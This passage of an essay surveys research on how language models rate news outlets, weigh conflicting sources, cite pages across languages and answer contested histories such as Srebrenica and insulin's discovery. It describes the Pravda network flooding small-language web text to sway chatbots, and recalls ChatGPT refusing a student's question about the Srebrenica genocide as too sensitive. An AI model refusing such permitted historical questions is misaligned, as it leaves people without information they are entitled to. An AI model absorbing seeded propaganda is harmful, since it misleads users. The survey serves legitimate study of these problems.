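A chatbot answering a Faroese reader's question about a fjord cannot inspect the fjord, so its answer depends on how much weight it gives each source. Some researchers study this weighting by asking models to rate news outlets. Others give models conflicting reports, or record which pages a system finds and cites.

### Asking models to rate outlets

Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate the credibility of the country's 20 most popular news outlets from 0 (very low) to 1 (very high). The models saw only each outlet's web address and could answer −1 if they did not know it. The models' ratings agreed more with one another (average correlation 0.72) than with those of 32 Bangladeshis from journalism and media studies (0.45).

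The gap in Bangladesh may not show foreign systems misjudging a local press, because it is no wider than the gap in a similar audit focused on the United States. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2025) ran nearly the same test on 7,523 news sites. Their models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another and 0.50 with expert ratings, a drop of 0.29, compared with 0.27 in Bangladesh. The Bangladesh test also covered only 20 outlets, so its measured correlation of 0.45 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.74.

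The comparison ratings also came from different kinds of people. Yang and Menczer used an existing list of expert ratings, which other researchers had compiled from six sets, some by professional fact-checkers. The Bangladeshi respondents, most of them aged 18 to 29, gave two outlets a perfect average of 1.0, probably because few respondents knew them, and no outlet scored below 0.60. When scores are this close, small disagreements are enough to lower a correlation. Raters can agree much more easily on a list that ranges from Reuters to notorious hoax sites.

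In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (2026), Neves, Jakob and Schmitt compared three models' ratings of 47 American and German outlets with the views of experts and the public. The models matched the experts closely and the public less well. The Bangladeshi respondents may have been more like an educated public than a panel of professional raters, which would also lower the agreement.

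Prama and Islam report that six of the nine models favoured outlets aligned with the Awami League, which governed Bangladesh until August 2024, over outlets aligned with its rival, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party. This finding is weaker than it sounds because the comparison relies on the models' own labels. Respondents labelled 19 of the 20 outlets independent, one as Awami League and none as Nationalist. The models' labels differed from the respondents' for 10% to 80% of the outlets, depending on the model. The form also offered no other party, so *The Daily Sangram*, long associated with the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami, counts as independent.

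Both papers report that larger models decline more often than smaller ones to rate outlets, though Prama and Islam also write that the smaller Llama models declined most. Yang and Menczer's evidence is clearer. All nine of their models declined more often for less popular sites, and only 41% of the sites got a rating from all nine. Smaller models were more likely to guess. Five of the nine mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has the same initials.

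A model that doesn't know a newspaper is right to decline to rate it. In Yang and Menczer's audit, models were less likely to rate less popular sites, but when they did give a rating, its accuracy had no clear link to the site's popularity. However, even the least popular sites in the audit were on an existing expert list, and most Faroese or Sámi outlets probably are not. Neither paper asked for ratings in a language other than English.

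### Ratings from a name

Models can rate outlets without reading them. In *Decoding AI Judgment* (2025), Loru, Nudo and colleagues gave six models the home pages of 2,286 English-language news sites and compared their ratings with NewsGuard's. They also tested the models with only the web address. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.86 with the page and 0.78 without it, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77. Most of what these two models needed to rate a site therefore came from what they had learned about its name in training. A model would have almost no such knowledge of a Faroese newspaper that English text hardly mentions.

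The models correctly identified 85–97% of the unreliable sites but did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rated 32% of the reliable sites unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. This error was most common for right-leaning outlets. Small outlets may benefit from the fact that GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 often gave "local news" as a reason for rating a site reliable, but so would any site that merely looks local.

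### Conflicting reports from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how models use sources instead of asking models for their opinion of them. They gave 13 openly downloadable models two short tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose one value. Because the people and the sources were invented, nothing in the model's training could favour either answer.

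The researchers first measured how probable the model made each answer when the tables named no source, and then added the sources:

preference = probability of answer A with sources − probability of answer A without them

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. The researchers then attribute table A to a town's civil registry and table B to a private person, and the probability rises to 75%. The difference of 20 percentage points measures the model's preference for the registry. Subtracting the 55% removes any bias the model already had toward answer A. The researchers also ran every pair in both orders to cancel any effect of position, and averaged the results over 7,440 pairs.

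All 13 models favoured information with a named source over information without one. Overall, they ranked government sources highest, then newspapers, then individuals, whether named people or social media accounts. Eleven ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All the models tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Most also slightly favoured a newspaper from the same place as the person or event in question.

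Forcing the models to choose could have produced this order of sources, since the tables didn't show which value was right. So the researchers added the option "Can't be answered". Most models rarely chose it, although Qwen2.5 32B gave it an average probability of 59% when no sources were named. Eleven models still produced the same order.

When the researchers asked the model directly which source was more credible, it usually showed the same preferences more strongly. In 38 of 195 comparisons, however, it significantly favoured one source when asked and the other when it had to choose between reports. Ratings like those from Bangladesh therefore may not predict which outlet a chatbot will follow.

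This ranking disadvantages communities whose knowledge rests with their elders. If a grandchild posts a herder's description of spring grazing online, the model receives it as information from a person or a user account, while it receives the ministry's version as government information. Such a ranking may be sensible for dates of birth, which a registry should have right, but it is a poor guide to where reindeer calved before anyone kept records. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that marginalised individuals can be more credible than institutions on some subjects. An elder's description might fare better if a museum archive or a local newspaper published it, because its source would then be an institution.

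Small newspapers would gain a little from being nearby but lose from having few readers. Even the gain is doubtful, because the researchers created their newspapers by putting invented place names into common American titles, such as "The … Herald", while the name of the Faroese newspaper *Dimmalætting* means "dawn" and contains no place name or English word for a newspaper. The test was entirely in English and used people's names from American records, and the researchers expect that the ranking may differ in other languages.

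### What repetition does to the order

Schuster and colleagues tested one government table against information from social media accounts, the source the models trusted least. Repeating a table reversed the models' order of trust. The figures are the changes in average preference under each arrangement, in percentage points.

| Arrangement of the social media information | Shift |
|---|---|
| Two accounts, each with its own copy of the table | 33.9 |
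| One account, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 |
| Two accounts, named together above a single table | 6.2 |

When the social media table appeared twice, all the models switched from favoring the government source to favoring social media, even if both copies came from one account. Naming a second account above a single table made little difference. The models responded mostly to the extra copy, although two people who agree are normally better evidence than one person who says the same thing twice.

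News sites often copy one another. If six business sites carry the salmon company's statement and only one site carries the Faroese newspaper's report, a search may return six near-identical pages against one. This experiment suggests that the copies would get too much weight. Unlike a large language area, a community with one newspaper has no other newsrooms that might publish a competing account.

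An instruction to ignore simple repetition helped, but not enough to restore the original ranking of sources. Retraining a small model, Gemma 3 4B, and telling it to consider credibility worked better. When a claim from a government source conflicted with an unsourced one, this combination cut the effect of repetition by 79% and kept about three quarters of the original preference. It would protect a lone newspaper against copied press releases. But the method aims to preserve the model's existing ranking, so the elder would still rank last.

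### Ten reports and a thousand

Even a system with no preference for famous outlets would trust an obscure one less, as an illustration with invented figures shows. Two newspapers are each right nine times in ten. The system has seen 10 checked reports from the small one, 9 of them correct, and 1,000 from the large one, 900 of them correct. It treats every new outlet as if it had already seen five correct reports and five wrong ones. Its estimates are:

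small newspaper: (9 + 5) ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.70

large newspaper: (900 + 5) ÷ (1,000 + 10) = 0.90

Suppose that the two newspapers contradict each other on a yes-or-no question and that their errors are independent. Under the system's ratings, the probability that only the small newspaper is correct is 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.07, and the probability that only the large one is correct is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. The system therefore gives the small newspaper a 21% chance (0.07 ÷ 0.34) of being right, when the true chance is 50%. If it must choose one answer, it will always choose the large newspaper's and be wrong in half of these cases.

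The same arithmetic raises the rating of a bad small outlet. If a small newspaper and a large one are each right one time in ten, the system estimates 0.30 for the small one and 0.10 for the large one. It overrates the bad small newspaper by as much as it underrated the good one.

In principle, an audit could tell ignorance from prejudice. Ignorance pulls the ratings of all little-known outlets towards the middle, which lowers those of good outlets and raises those of bad ones, while prejudice against small-language outlets would lower both. The audit would need a set of good and bad outlets in the same small language whose accuracy had already been checked, and no published study seems to have one. The models that Loru and colleagues tested erred mostly towards distrust, but that study did not compare small outlets with large ones.

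The estimate of 0.70 is fair given the evidence the system has, so it meets the standard of credibility in proportion to evidence. It can still be unjust that the system has so little evidence. Seventy checked reports, 63 of them correct, would raise the estimate to (63 + 5) ÷ (70 + 10) = 0.85, and one person who reads the language could probably do the checking in a few weeks. A developer that knows its system keeps overruling the only local newspaper, and does not pay for this checking, can hardly blame the lack of evidence on bad luck. If the developer initially assumes that English-language newspapers get nine reports out of ten right and Faroese ones only five, it also needs evidence for the difference.

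The 13 models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment had no record of the invented newspapers' accuracy, and favoured the one with the larger circulation because of that figure alone. Treating larger circulation as a sign of accuracy is a stereotype in Fricker's neutral sense, and it may be roughly right for newspapers in one country. But it is not a fair way to compare newspapers across languages, because no Faroese newspaper can have more readers than there are people who read Faroese.

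### Which languages' pages systems find and cite

A language model can rely on a newspaper only if the system retrieves it. After the search, a program called a reranker usually picks the most promising pages for the model. *All Languages Matter* (2026) found that rerankers favoured pages in English and in the language of the question. With one widely used reranker, these made up about 60% of the candidates. The preference for the question's language should help a Faroese newspaper when the question is in Faroese, but both preferences work against a Danish inspection report, even if it has the best evidence about the fjord.

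Ki, Carpuat and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Nepotism*, tested the next step, in which the model writes its answer and cites its sources. They gave six models an English question, several numbered documents that helped answer it, and a sentence from a finished answer, cut off just before the citation. They checked whether the model's most likely next token was the number of the right document. In each comparison they translated only that document and left the others in English. The table gives the percentage of correct citations for four of the models.

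| Model | English | French | Arabic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 60.0 | 48.5 | 43.2 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4 | 62.9 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86.2 | 79.0 | 78.4 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.9 | 77.4 | 67.3 | 67.3 |

Translating the document into Swahili lowered citation accuracy by 12 to 38 points across all six models. Accuracy also fell in every other language, and the models sometimes cited an irrelevant English document instead of a relevant one in another language. When the question was not in English, they favoured documents in the question's language.

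Some of what Ki and colleagues call a preference must be poor comprehension. Aya 23 has the largest loss in Swahili, which is not among the 23 languages its developers chose. Bad translations may also account for some of the loss, because Google Translate produced the documents. The cause hardly matters to a Swahili newspaper, since another page gets the citation either way, but it does matter for the remedy. More Swahili training would fix poor comprehension but might not change a tendency to cite English sources.

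Citation counts from ordinary use are harder to interpret. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) warns that "structural priors" can dominate such measures. For example, if most good pages on a subject are in English, even a system with no language preference will cite mostly English pages.

Consumer products can still cite sources unevenly across languages, which is worrying. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put three mental health questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews in seven languages, including Nepali and Twi, which is spoken in Ghana. ChatGPT averaged 17.5 sources per answer in English and 4.3 in Twi, and 10 of its 30 Twi answers had none. Perplexity cited about the same number in every language. The problem extended beyond low-resource languages, as 7 of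 ChatGPT's 30 Japanese answers lacked sources.

In Twi and Nepali answers, 3.3% of the citations went to websites with a national domain, such as Ghana's .gh, compared with 38% for Japanese and Spanish. When Nguyen and colleagues also counted pages whose address showed that they were in the language of the question, the figure for Twi rose from 2.5% to 37.6%. So a Twi speaker often gets a page in Twi, but usually from an international site, which may explain depression well without listing a crisis line in Ghana.

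Suzgun and colleagues show how a model can replace a local fact with one from an outside page. A BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English pages gave 10–12%, which covered a different scope and time. Models that answered in Hindi from the English pages got the question wrong without inventing anything. Failed searches were concentrated on village incidents, local administration and statements by people whom the English-language press rarely covers.

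A publisher's own choices also affect citations. The BBC tries to stop AI companies from collecting its pages. Grok cited it in 28.5% of answers, while GPT-5 almost never cited it and Claude never did. The BBC's facts reached GPT-5 and Claude through other outlets that had reported the same news. If a Faroese newspaper blocked AI companies, there would usually be no other outlet carrying the same news.

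Citing more local sources does not always improve an answer. In *How five AI models source Iran-related information in Persian*, the fact-checking site Factnameh tested the models with 240 questions, most in Persian, on protests, the hijab, the nuclear programme and other subjects, with web search on. Some questions were neutral, and others used the vocabulary of the state or of the opposition. ChatGPT relied mostly on international media. About 2% of its sources were aligned with the Iranian state and 7% were exile media. The figures were 16% and 18% for DeepSeek, and 16% and 17% for Mistral. Gemini drew 20% of its sources from exile media and cited no international outlets.

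Gemini, DeepSeek and Mistral also tended to adopt the question's framing, so state vocabulary produced answers closer to the state's account. ChatGPT and Claude more often treated the framing as a claim to examine. This was a pilot that put each question to each model once, and the researchers judged the answers themselves. But it shows a difficulty with local sources in an unfree country. The outlets inside Iran that a search finds most easily may be close to the state, while the independent Persian ones are often abroad, so a rule that favoured outlets based in the country would favour the government.

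### Publishers who fill the gap

In a language with few pages, a propaganda network can supply a large share of the text with relatively few articles. The Russian-run Pravda network, whose Danish site misled Copilot about the pilot in Ukraine, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a model for European languages. If 1% of those articles were in a single small language, that would be more than 36,000, over four times as many as the Northern Sámi Wikipedia contains. In autumn 2024 the network moved to 63 sub-sites aimed at 49 countries, according to DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025). By April 2026 it had 370 websites, 286 of them active, according to a NewsGuard count in bb.lv's *Estonians Accuse Flagship European AI of Spreading Russian Propaganda* (2026).

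One of its sites is in te reo Māori, a small language. The NZ Herald asked Māori language experts to assess it, and they disagreed. Haami Piripi, a former head of the Māori Language Commission, was sure that a fluent speaker had at least checked the text, because it contained local sayings. Aroha Turner, who runs a translation service, said an expert translator thought it was probably machine-made, with clumsy cultural terms and inconsistent spelling. If experts cannot agree, a filter that looks for bad Māori will also have difficulty judging the text. Model judges tend to favour translated-sounding text in languages with little data, so they might keep the site in a training collection.

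Some researchers think the network writes more for AI systems than for readers, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". NewsGuard reported in 2025 that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues object in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, chose obscure ones, and counted answers as repeating a claim even when they flagged it as disinformation.

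Alyukov and colleagues asked four chatbots 13 questions from locations in Britain and Switzerland and got 416 answers. Only 5% repeated a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site, almost all of them from Copilot. The citations appeared in answers to questions about narrow claims that hardly anyone else had covered, such as stories about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers conclude that the citations result from a shortage of reliable pages rather than successful manipulation.

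The two explanations are more compatible than this suggests, since a network can exploit a shortage of sources by publishing where nobody else does. All the questions were also in English, the language with the fewest gaps. In Māori or Faroese, a question about almost any local matter is narrow. Re:Baltica found Pravda or Sputnik pages among the sources for some answers in Latvian, though the answers mostly rejected the Kremlin's claims. Nobody appears to have run Alyukov and colleagues' comparison in a small language.

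The developers of *TildeOpen* removed the Pravda network's known sites from their training text in every language. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it misses material that has spread to other sites. Re:Baltica traced some Kremlin claims in language models' Latvian answers to Wikipedia articles. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found 922 Russian Wikipedia entries that used the network's sites as sources.

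*SWARM* (2026) tested a blocklist of known propaganda outlets on 2,183 search results in nine languages. Trained coders read the results and marked those that supported a Russian propaganda narrative. The blocklist missed most of these pages because such pages also appeared on mainstream sites. Models that read the pages did better, but the best one reached an F1 of only 0.73. The smaller models often mistook pages that discussed a narrative for pages that supported it. In a community with one newspaper, a filter that made this mistake could remove the only local article refuting the propaganda.

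## Audits of contested histories

Russia celebrates Radio Day on 7 May in honour of Alexander Popov, who demonstrated a radio receiver in 1895. Italians and most other people credit Guglielmo Marconi with inventing radio. More documents would not settle the dispute, because the two countries count different achievements as the invention. Researchers have asked language models about such disputes to test whether a model's account of the past changes with the language of the question.

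### Credit for inventions

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, chose 21 inventions and discoveries that people of different nations claim, such as the telephone, insulin and printing with movable type. They asked eleven widely used models about each one in twelve languages. Some questions were open ("Who invented X?") and others named two rival claimants. They asked every question five times and got 75,896 usable answers. A model judge recorded which claimants each answer named and whether it treated the credit as settled. A second judge from another company checked most of the answers and agreed with 98.4% of the decisions about names.

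Only 4.6% of answers presented a single claimant as settled fact and mentioned no rival, which the researchers call erasure. Another 34.9% named a main claimant but acknowledged a rival or a dispute, and 60.5% presented the credit as unsettled. The overall erasure rate understates the problem because more than four fifths of the questions already named two rivals. Erasure was 3.1% for those questions and 11.2% for the open-ended ones. Naming a rival in the question therefore makes erasure less likely, but only someone who has already heard of the rival can do that.

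Erasure was also much more common in some disputes than in others, reaching 23.6% for insulin, 16.2% for the liquid-fuel rocket and 10% for the aeroplane, compared with 0.8% for the radio and none for calculus. In the three disputes with the highest rates, a famous English-speaking claimant (Frederick Banting, Robert Goddard, the Wright brothers) has less famous rivals from elsewhere. Across models, the rate ranged from 0.7% for GLM-5.1 to 11.5% for Grok 4.3. Short answers leave less room for rivals, but Qwen3.6-plus erased them in 10.3% of its answers, which were among the longest.

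The researchers linked each claimant to the main language of the country that claims him. The table shows the percentage of answers that named a claimant when the question was in his linked language and when it was in one of the other eleven. An answer may name a claimant without endorsing his claim.

| Claimant | Dispute | Linked language | Asked in that language | Asked in the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
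| Popov | Radio | Russian | 85 | 48 |
| Bi Sheng | Movable type | Chinese | 98 | 79 |
| Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | Portuguese | 81 | 66 |
| Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89 | 83 |
| Bell | Telephone | English | 100 | 100 |
| Scheele | Oxygen | Swedish | 86 | 87 |
| Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68 | 69 |

Guey and colleagues find that asking in the language linked to a claimant multiplies the odds that an answer names him by 1.80. That raises a 50% chance to 64%, but a 90% chance only to 94%. The average gain across all claimants is 6.3 percentage points. Popov is an exception, as his odds rise about sixfold. The 95% confidence interval for the overall odds ratio runs from 1.33 to 2.43, so the average effect is clear but its size is uncertain.

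That estimate adjusts for the length of the answer, the form of the question, the claimant's prominence in the dispute, and how many of eight kinds of national honour he has received, such as a public holiday, a stamp or a statue. Answers in the linked language were slightly shorter than others, so the extra names don't come from longer answers. The effect also held when the researchers dropped any single dispute or model, and when they kept only claimants whose names look the same in every Latin-alphabet language tested. That last check matters because a judge might overlook a Russian name spelled in Latin letters.

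As a control, the researchers included magnetic resonance imaging, whose three main claimants are all linked to English. The question language should make no difference in this case, and the researchers report little or no effect. But their detailed results show that asking in English raised the three claimants' rates by 2 to 4 points, so a gain of that size for anyone else may mean nothing. Meucci's gain of 6 points is only slightly larger.

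### What the language effect leaves unexplained

One possible explanation is that Russian text mentions Popov more often than English text does. Guey and colleagues ran a rough test of this idea by measuring the length of each claimant's Wikipedia article in each language. Controlling for article length reduced the odds ratio for language only slightly in that comparison, from 1.59 to 1.50. Wikipedia is a poor stand-in for the newspapers and schoolbooks that a model also learns from, so the explanation may still be right.

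National honours don't fully explain the effect either. It was stronger for claimants with more honours, but Choe Yun-ui, a Korean associated with early metal type, gained 11 points in Korean without any. The models answered in the language of the question 99.2% of the time, so it is unclear whether the language of the question or that of the answer causes the effect. Asking in Russian for an answer in English would help to separate the two, and the researchers call this the most informative next experiment.

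The most important result for small languages is in the supplementary tables. Danish, Swedish and Romanian have the fewest speakers of the languages in the study, and none of their claimants gained by more than a point. The Danish anatomist Thomas Bartholin and his Swedish rival Olof Rudbeck had little room to gain, because answers in all languages named them about 95% of the time. But the Swedish chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele had some room, and the Romanian physiologist Nicolae Paulescu had plenty. Sweden has honoured Scheele in five of the eight ways, as many as China has for Bi Sheng.

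Paulescu's 68% probably overstates how often ordinary users hear of him, because two of every three insulin questions already contained his name. With only one or two claimants per language, the study can't separate the effect of a small language from that of one man's reputation. The results still fit the researchers' warning that communities with little text online cannot count on even this advantage in their own language.

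### Fourteen statements about Romania

The dispute over credit for insulin is mild compared with those over Transylvania, which Romania gained from Hungary after the First World War. For *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) wrote 14 statements about Romania's past with advice from a professional medievalist. They put the statements to 13 models in Romanian, Hungarian, English and Russian, asking first for a yes or no, then a score from 1 to 10, then a short essay.

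Each language's score measures how closely its usual answer matched the consensus across all models and languages, with 1 as full agreement. Hungarian scored 0.38 on the statement that Transylvania's population was predominantly Romanian in 1918. Russian scored 0.31 on whether the Roman province of Dacia kept its population, language and culture after the emperor Aurelian withdrew. Romanians cite this continuity as evidence that their ancestors were there before the Hungarians. Russian scored 0.15 on whether the early contributions of the communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu to people's welfare were "irrefutable".

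Cocu and colleagues attribute these gaps to national narratives in the training text. That is plausible for the Hungarian answers about Transylvania, but the correct answer there depends on whether "predominantly" means more than half, since Hungary's own 1910 census found that a little over half the region's population spoke Romanian as their mother tongue. The explanation is weaker for the Russian answers about Ceaușescu, because a slightly softer Russian word for "irrefutable" could have produced the same gap.

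The models were also inconsistent, giving the same yes or no across four identical runs in only 75% to 81% of cases, depending on the language. Their scores out of 10 often contradicted their yes or no answers. Some of the differences between languages must therefore be ordinary instability. A forced yes or no also suits some statements badly because facts alone don't settle them. One such statement is that the Treaty of Trianon, which gave Transylvania to Romania, was a historical injustice to the Hungarian population.

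A model could learn two national accounts of the same event from Wikipedia. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) compares Romanian and Russian articles on Bessarabia, a region that the Soviet Union took from Romania in 1940 and that now lies mostly in Moldova. It uses a model to score whether each version presents the Soviet action as occupation or as liberation. The two versions could leave readers with opposite impressions even if all their dates were correct.

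### Borders, and documents about them

*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) was the earliest large audit of this kind. It collected 251 disputed territories in a dataset called BorderLines and asked models who owned each one, in the languages of the rival countries. GPT-4, now long out of date, named the country in control 76.9% of the time when asked in that country's language and 63.2% when asked in a rival's. Asked about Crimea, it answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian, and both times noted the annexation's legal status.

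The gap shrank from 13.7 points to 6.9 when the researchers told GPT-4 to answer as a United Nations peacekeeper, and grew to 20.3 when they told it to answer as a citizen of the country concerned. So GPT-4 had learned more than one account, and the prompt influenced which one it gave. The researchers used the country in control as the reference answer, but a country can control land to which it has a weak claim.

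In a later version, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, gave models Wikipedia passages to read before answering and measured consistency, or how often a model gives the same answer in different languages. Passages in several languages improved consistency more reliably than passages in the question's language alone. For Cohere's Command-R, consistency rose from 64% without passages to 74% with passages in the question's language and 79% with passages in several languages. For GPT-4o-mini, passages in the question's language alone lowered it from 79% to 72%.

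GPT-4o used the same neutral English passage about the Spratly Islands, which six governments claim in whole or in part, to explain why the islands are Vietnamese when asked in Vietnamese and why they are Chinese when asked in Chinese.

Where a model was developed can also affect its answers. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tested five models on four East Asian disputes, including the one between Korea and China over the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo. On plain facts, the models' answers mostly followed the language of the question. On the disputes, they also leaned towards the country where the model was developed. The test had only 64 questions about the disputes, and four of the five models were small.

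### Small nations and larger neighbours

In 1940 the Soviet Union occupied and annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the Kremlin still describes as voluntary accession. Re:Baltica asked five chatbots what they knew about the occupation, and most clearly described it as one. Claude's answer in Russian began with "the accession of these countries to the USSR" and added that the Baltic states and most of the world consider it an occupation. This is accurate about opinions, but it presents a well-documented military takeover as a matter of opinion.

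Estonia has built its own benchmark for such cases, and several news outlets reported its results this year. According to bb.lv, the Estonian Language Institute put 75 questions in three languages to 60 models and found that all four models from the French company Mistral were prone to Russian propaganda. *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda*, a news article about the benchmark, says that the institute chose its 14 themes with Propastop, a volunteer defence group. The themes include the annexation of the Baltic states and the history of NATO. The benchmark ranks models by how well they avoid positions that Russia uses in its strategic narratives. This works well for the annexation but less well for NATO, because a state can use a true statement in its propaganda, and a model that repeats the statement has not necessarily been influenced by the propaganda.

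Ukraine has tens of millions of people, but its account of its history also competes with that of a larger neighbour. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, took ten Russian claims, such as that Ukrainians and Russians are "one people", and asked four versions of Google's Gemma 3 how probable the well-supported account was in each case. Lapa, the version adapted for Ukrainian, did worst in Russian, giving the well-supported accounts an average probability of 50.5%, while a version adapted for Russian gave them 78%. Adapting a model to a nation's language therefore does not ensure that it gives high probability to well-supported accounts of that nation's history.

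The widest gap was on the claim that Ukraine has a Nazi regime. Lapa gave the well-supported account, which rejects this claim, 30%, and the Russian-adapted model gave it 95%, although both listed mostly the same facts, including the poor election results of Ukraine's far right. The Russian-adapted model discounted the opposing arguments as propaganda, while Lapa treated them as one school of historical thought. The researchers suspect that Russian text contains more refutations of these claims than the Ukrainian text used to adapt Lapa, but they did not examine either collection.

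Answers about Bucha, where Russian troops killed hundreds of civilians in 2022, were the steadiest in the study. Lapa never gave the documented account less than 60%. But 60% leaves up to 40% for the claim that the massacre was staged, and no serious historian would give that claim so much weight. The percentages are also unreliable. In one Russian answer, plain Gemma wrote that the evidence for a distinct Ukrainian nation was significantly stronger, then gave that view a probability of 35%. A more casual version of the same question produced 75%.

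The language of a question also affects leading chatbots' answers. Samokhodskyi, who founded the research group Policy Genome, tested six chatbots on seven questions about Russia's war in Ukraine and found that the language changes how likely an answer is to contain propaganda. One question was whether the Bucha massacre was staged. Euronews (2026) reports that Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, refused to answer in English. Seven questions can show that answers differ between languages, but they are too few to show how often. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) examines chatbot answers, collected in 2023, about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. Inaccurate answers from Bard, as Google's chatbot was then called, were almost twice as common in Russian as in Ukrainian or English, while ChatGPT's accuracy varied less.

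In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) studied how answers fail rather than how they differ by language. They collected 500 events from 45 countries, wrote a factual and a revisionist summary of each, and had five medium-sized models write about them in English in eleven formats, from fact-checks to museum labels. Three model judges compared each text with the factual summary and decided that 10.6% to 31.6% of the texts, depending on the model, were not close to it.

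Very few of these failing texts endorsed the revisionist version outright. For most models, the most common fault was softening, such as calling a genocide "population displacement during conflict". The second most common was false balance, which presents both versions as equally valid. It made up 44.7% of the failing texts from Grok-3-mini. When the researchers explicitly asked for the revisionist version, for instance by requesting a patriotic defence of the country, between 81% and 97% of the texts failed.

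The failure rate was 49% for Estonia, based on three events, and 12% for Russia and the Soviet Union, based on 76. The Estonian sample is too small to be strong evidence that models treat small nations' histories worse. Guinea is a better case, with a failure rate of 38% across 50 events. Little has been written about Guinea in English, and Ortu and colleagues suggest that a shortage of good English sources leaves models more open to other versions of events. However, no professional historian helped write the summaries, and some contain mistakes. One Guinean entry dates the country's "Cultural Revolution" to 1960 in its title and 1968 in its text.

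### What a fair answer about insulin would contain

Li and colleagues argued in the BorderLines paper that a model should not change the facts it gives people to suit what they may want to hear. Cultures can differ on the colour of a wedding dress without contradicting each other, but rival claims to the same land are contradictory. On this view, a good model gives the same answer in every language.

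The models already meet this standard on insulin, yet they leave out every rival more often than in any other dispute. Whatever the language, they name Banting almost always and Paulescu about 69% of the time. A model can be consistent by making the same omission in twelve languages. In the later experiment with Wikipedia passages, models given only English passages gave the most consistent answers.

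A model should give the same facts about the discovery of insulin in every language. In 1921 Paulescu published experiments in which an extract of pancreas lowered the blood sugar of dogs. In January 1922 Banting's team in Toronto treated a patient, and in 1923 Banting shared the Nobel Prize with John Macleod, the head of the laboratory. People can accept all of this and still disagree about whether showing the effect or producing a usable treatment counts as the discovery, and historical records can't settle that question.

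Others think a Romanian who asks about insulin in Romanian should hear the Romanian account. Guey and colleagues accept that a Russian user may be well served by hearing about Popov. But a Romanian pupil may well have learned about Paulescu at school, and a pupil in Ohio probably hasn't. If models mentioned him only in Romanian, the information would reach the people more likely to know it already, so the Romanian account is most useful in English.

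A third position is that every answer should state the dispute. For inventions, this is the best of the three, because it adds only a sentence or two and misleads nobody. The emphasis can still differ by language. An answer in Romanian could explain why the Nobel committee's choice still rankles, and an answer in English could explain who Paulescu was, as long as both give the same facts and the same reason for the disagreement.

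### The same standards at Srebrenica

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys after capturing Srebrenica. Investigators opened the mass graves and identified nearly 7,000 of the victims by DNA. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and the International Court of Justice both ruled that it was genocide. Some politicians and writers still deny it. *How Srebrenica Genocide denial learned to speak the language of debate* (Spaić, 2026) describes denial that presents itself as one side of a discussion. Spaić quotes Munira Subašić, who lost 22 members of her immediate family and told the UN General Assembly in 2025 how hard it is to live with such denial.

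Describing this dispute the way one would describe the dispute over insulin would do harm. "Some call it genocide, while others disagree" accurately reports what people say, but it implies that the evidence is evenly divided. Leaving the denial out altogether is not much better, because a student in Bosnia will hear it anyway and needs to know how it compares with the evidence. An answer should include the denial as a fact about politics since 1995, not as a rival account of what happened that July.

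Models can also fail by refusing to answer. Detektor (2025) interviewed Ema Ramić, a student from Tuzla, who visited Srebrenica with friends and asked ChatGPT about the genocide. She recalls being told that the topic was too sensitive to answer, and she and her classmates turned to their teachers and families instead. This is one person's memory of a chatbot in about 2024, but a test of whether answers are consistent across languages would miss such a refusal if the model refused in every language.

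Preferring the local account doesn't help either, because the survivors and many of the deniers are equally local. Bosnian and Serbian are so close that their speakers understand one another, and a model probably learns much of its Bosnian from Serbian text. The survivors deserve belief because the graves, the DNA and the court records support them. In other cases the most accessible local account is the government's. The comparison of 37 countries by Waight and colleagues suggests that this danger is greater where the press is less free. A small nation can also have crimes of its own to acknowledge. Cocu and colleagues included the statement that Romania's wartime Antonescu regime was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania, and answers in all four languages, including Romanian, agreed almost perfectly.

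Language models should give readers in Belgrade, Tuzla and London the same account of who killed whom at Srebrenica, roughly how many died and what the courts decided. Local accounts can add what these events meant to the people who lived through them, which the court records only partly convey.

### How to tell a dispute from a denial

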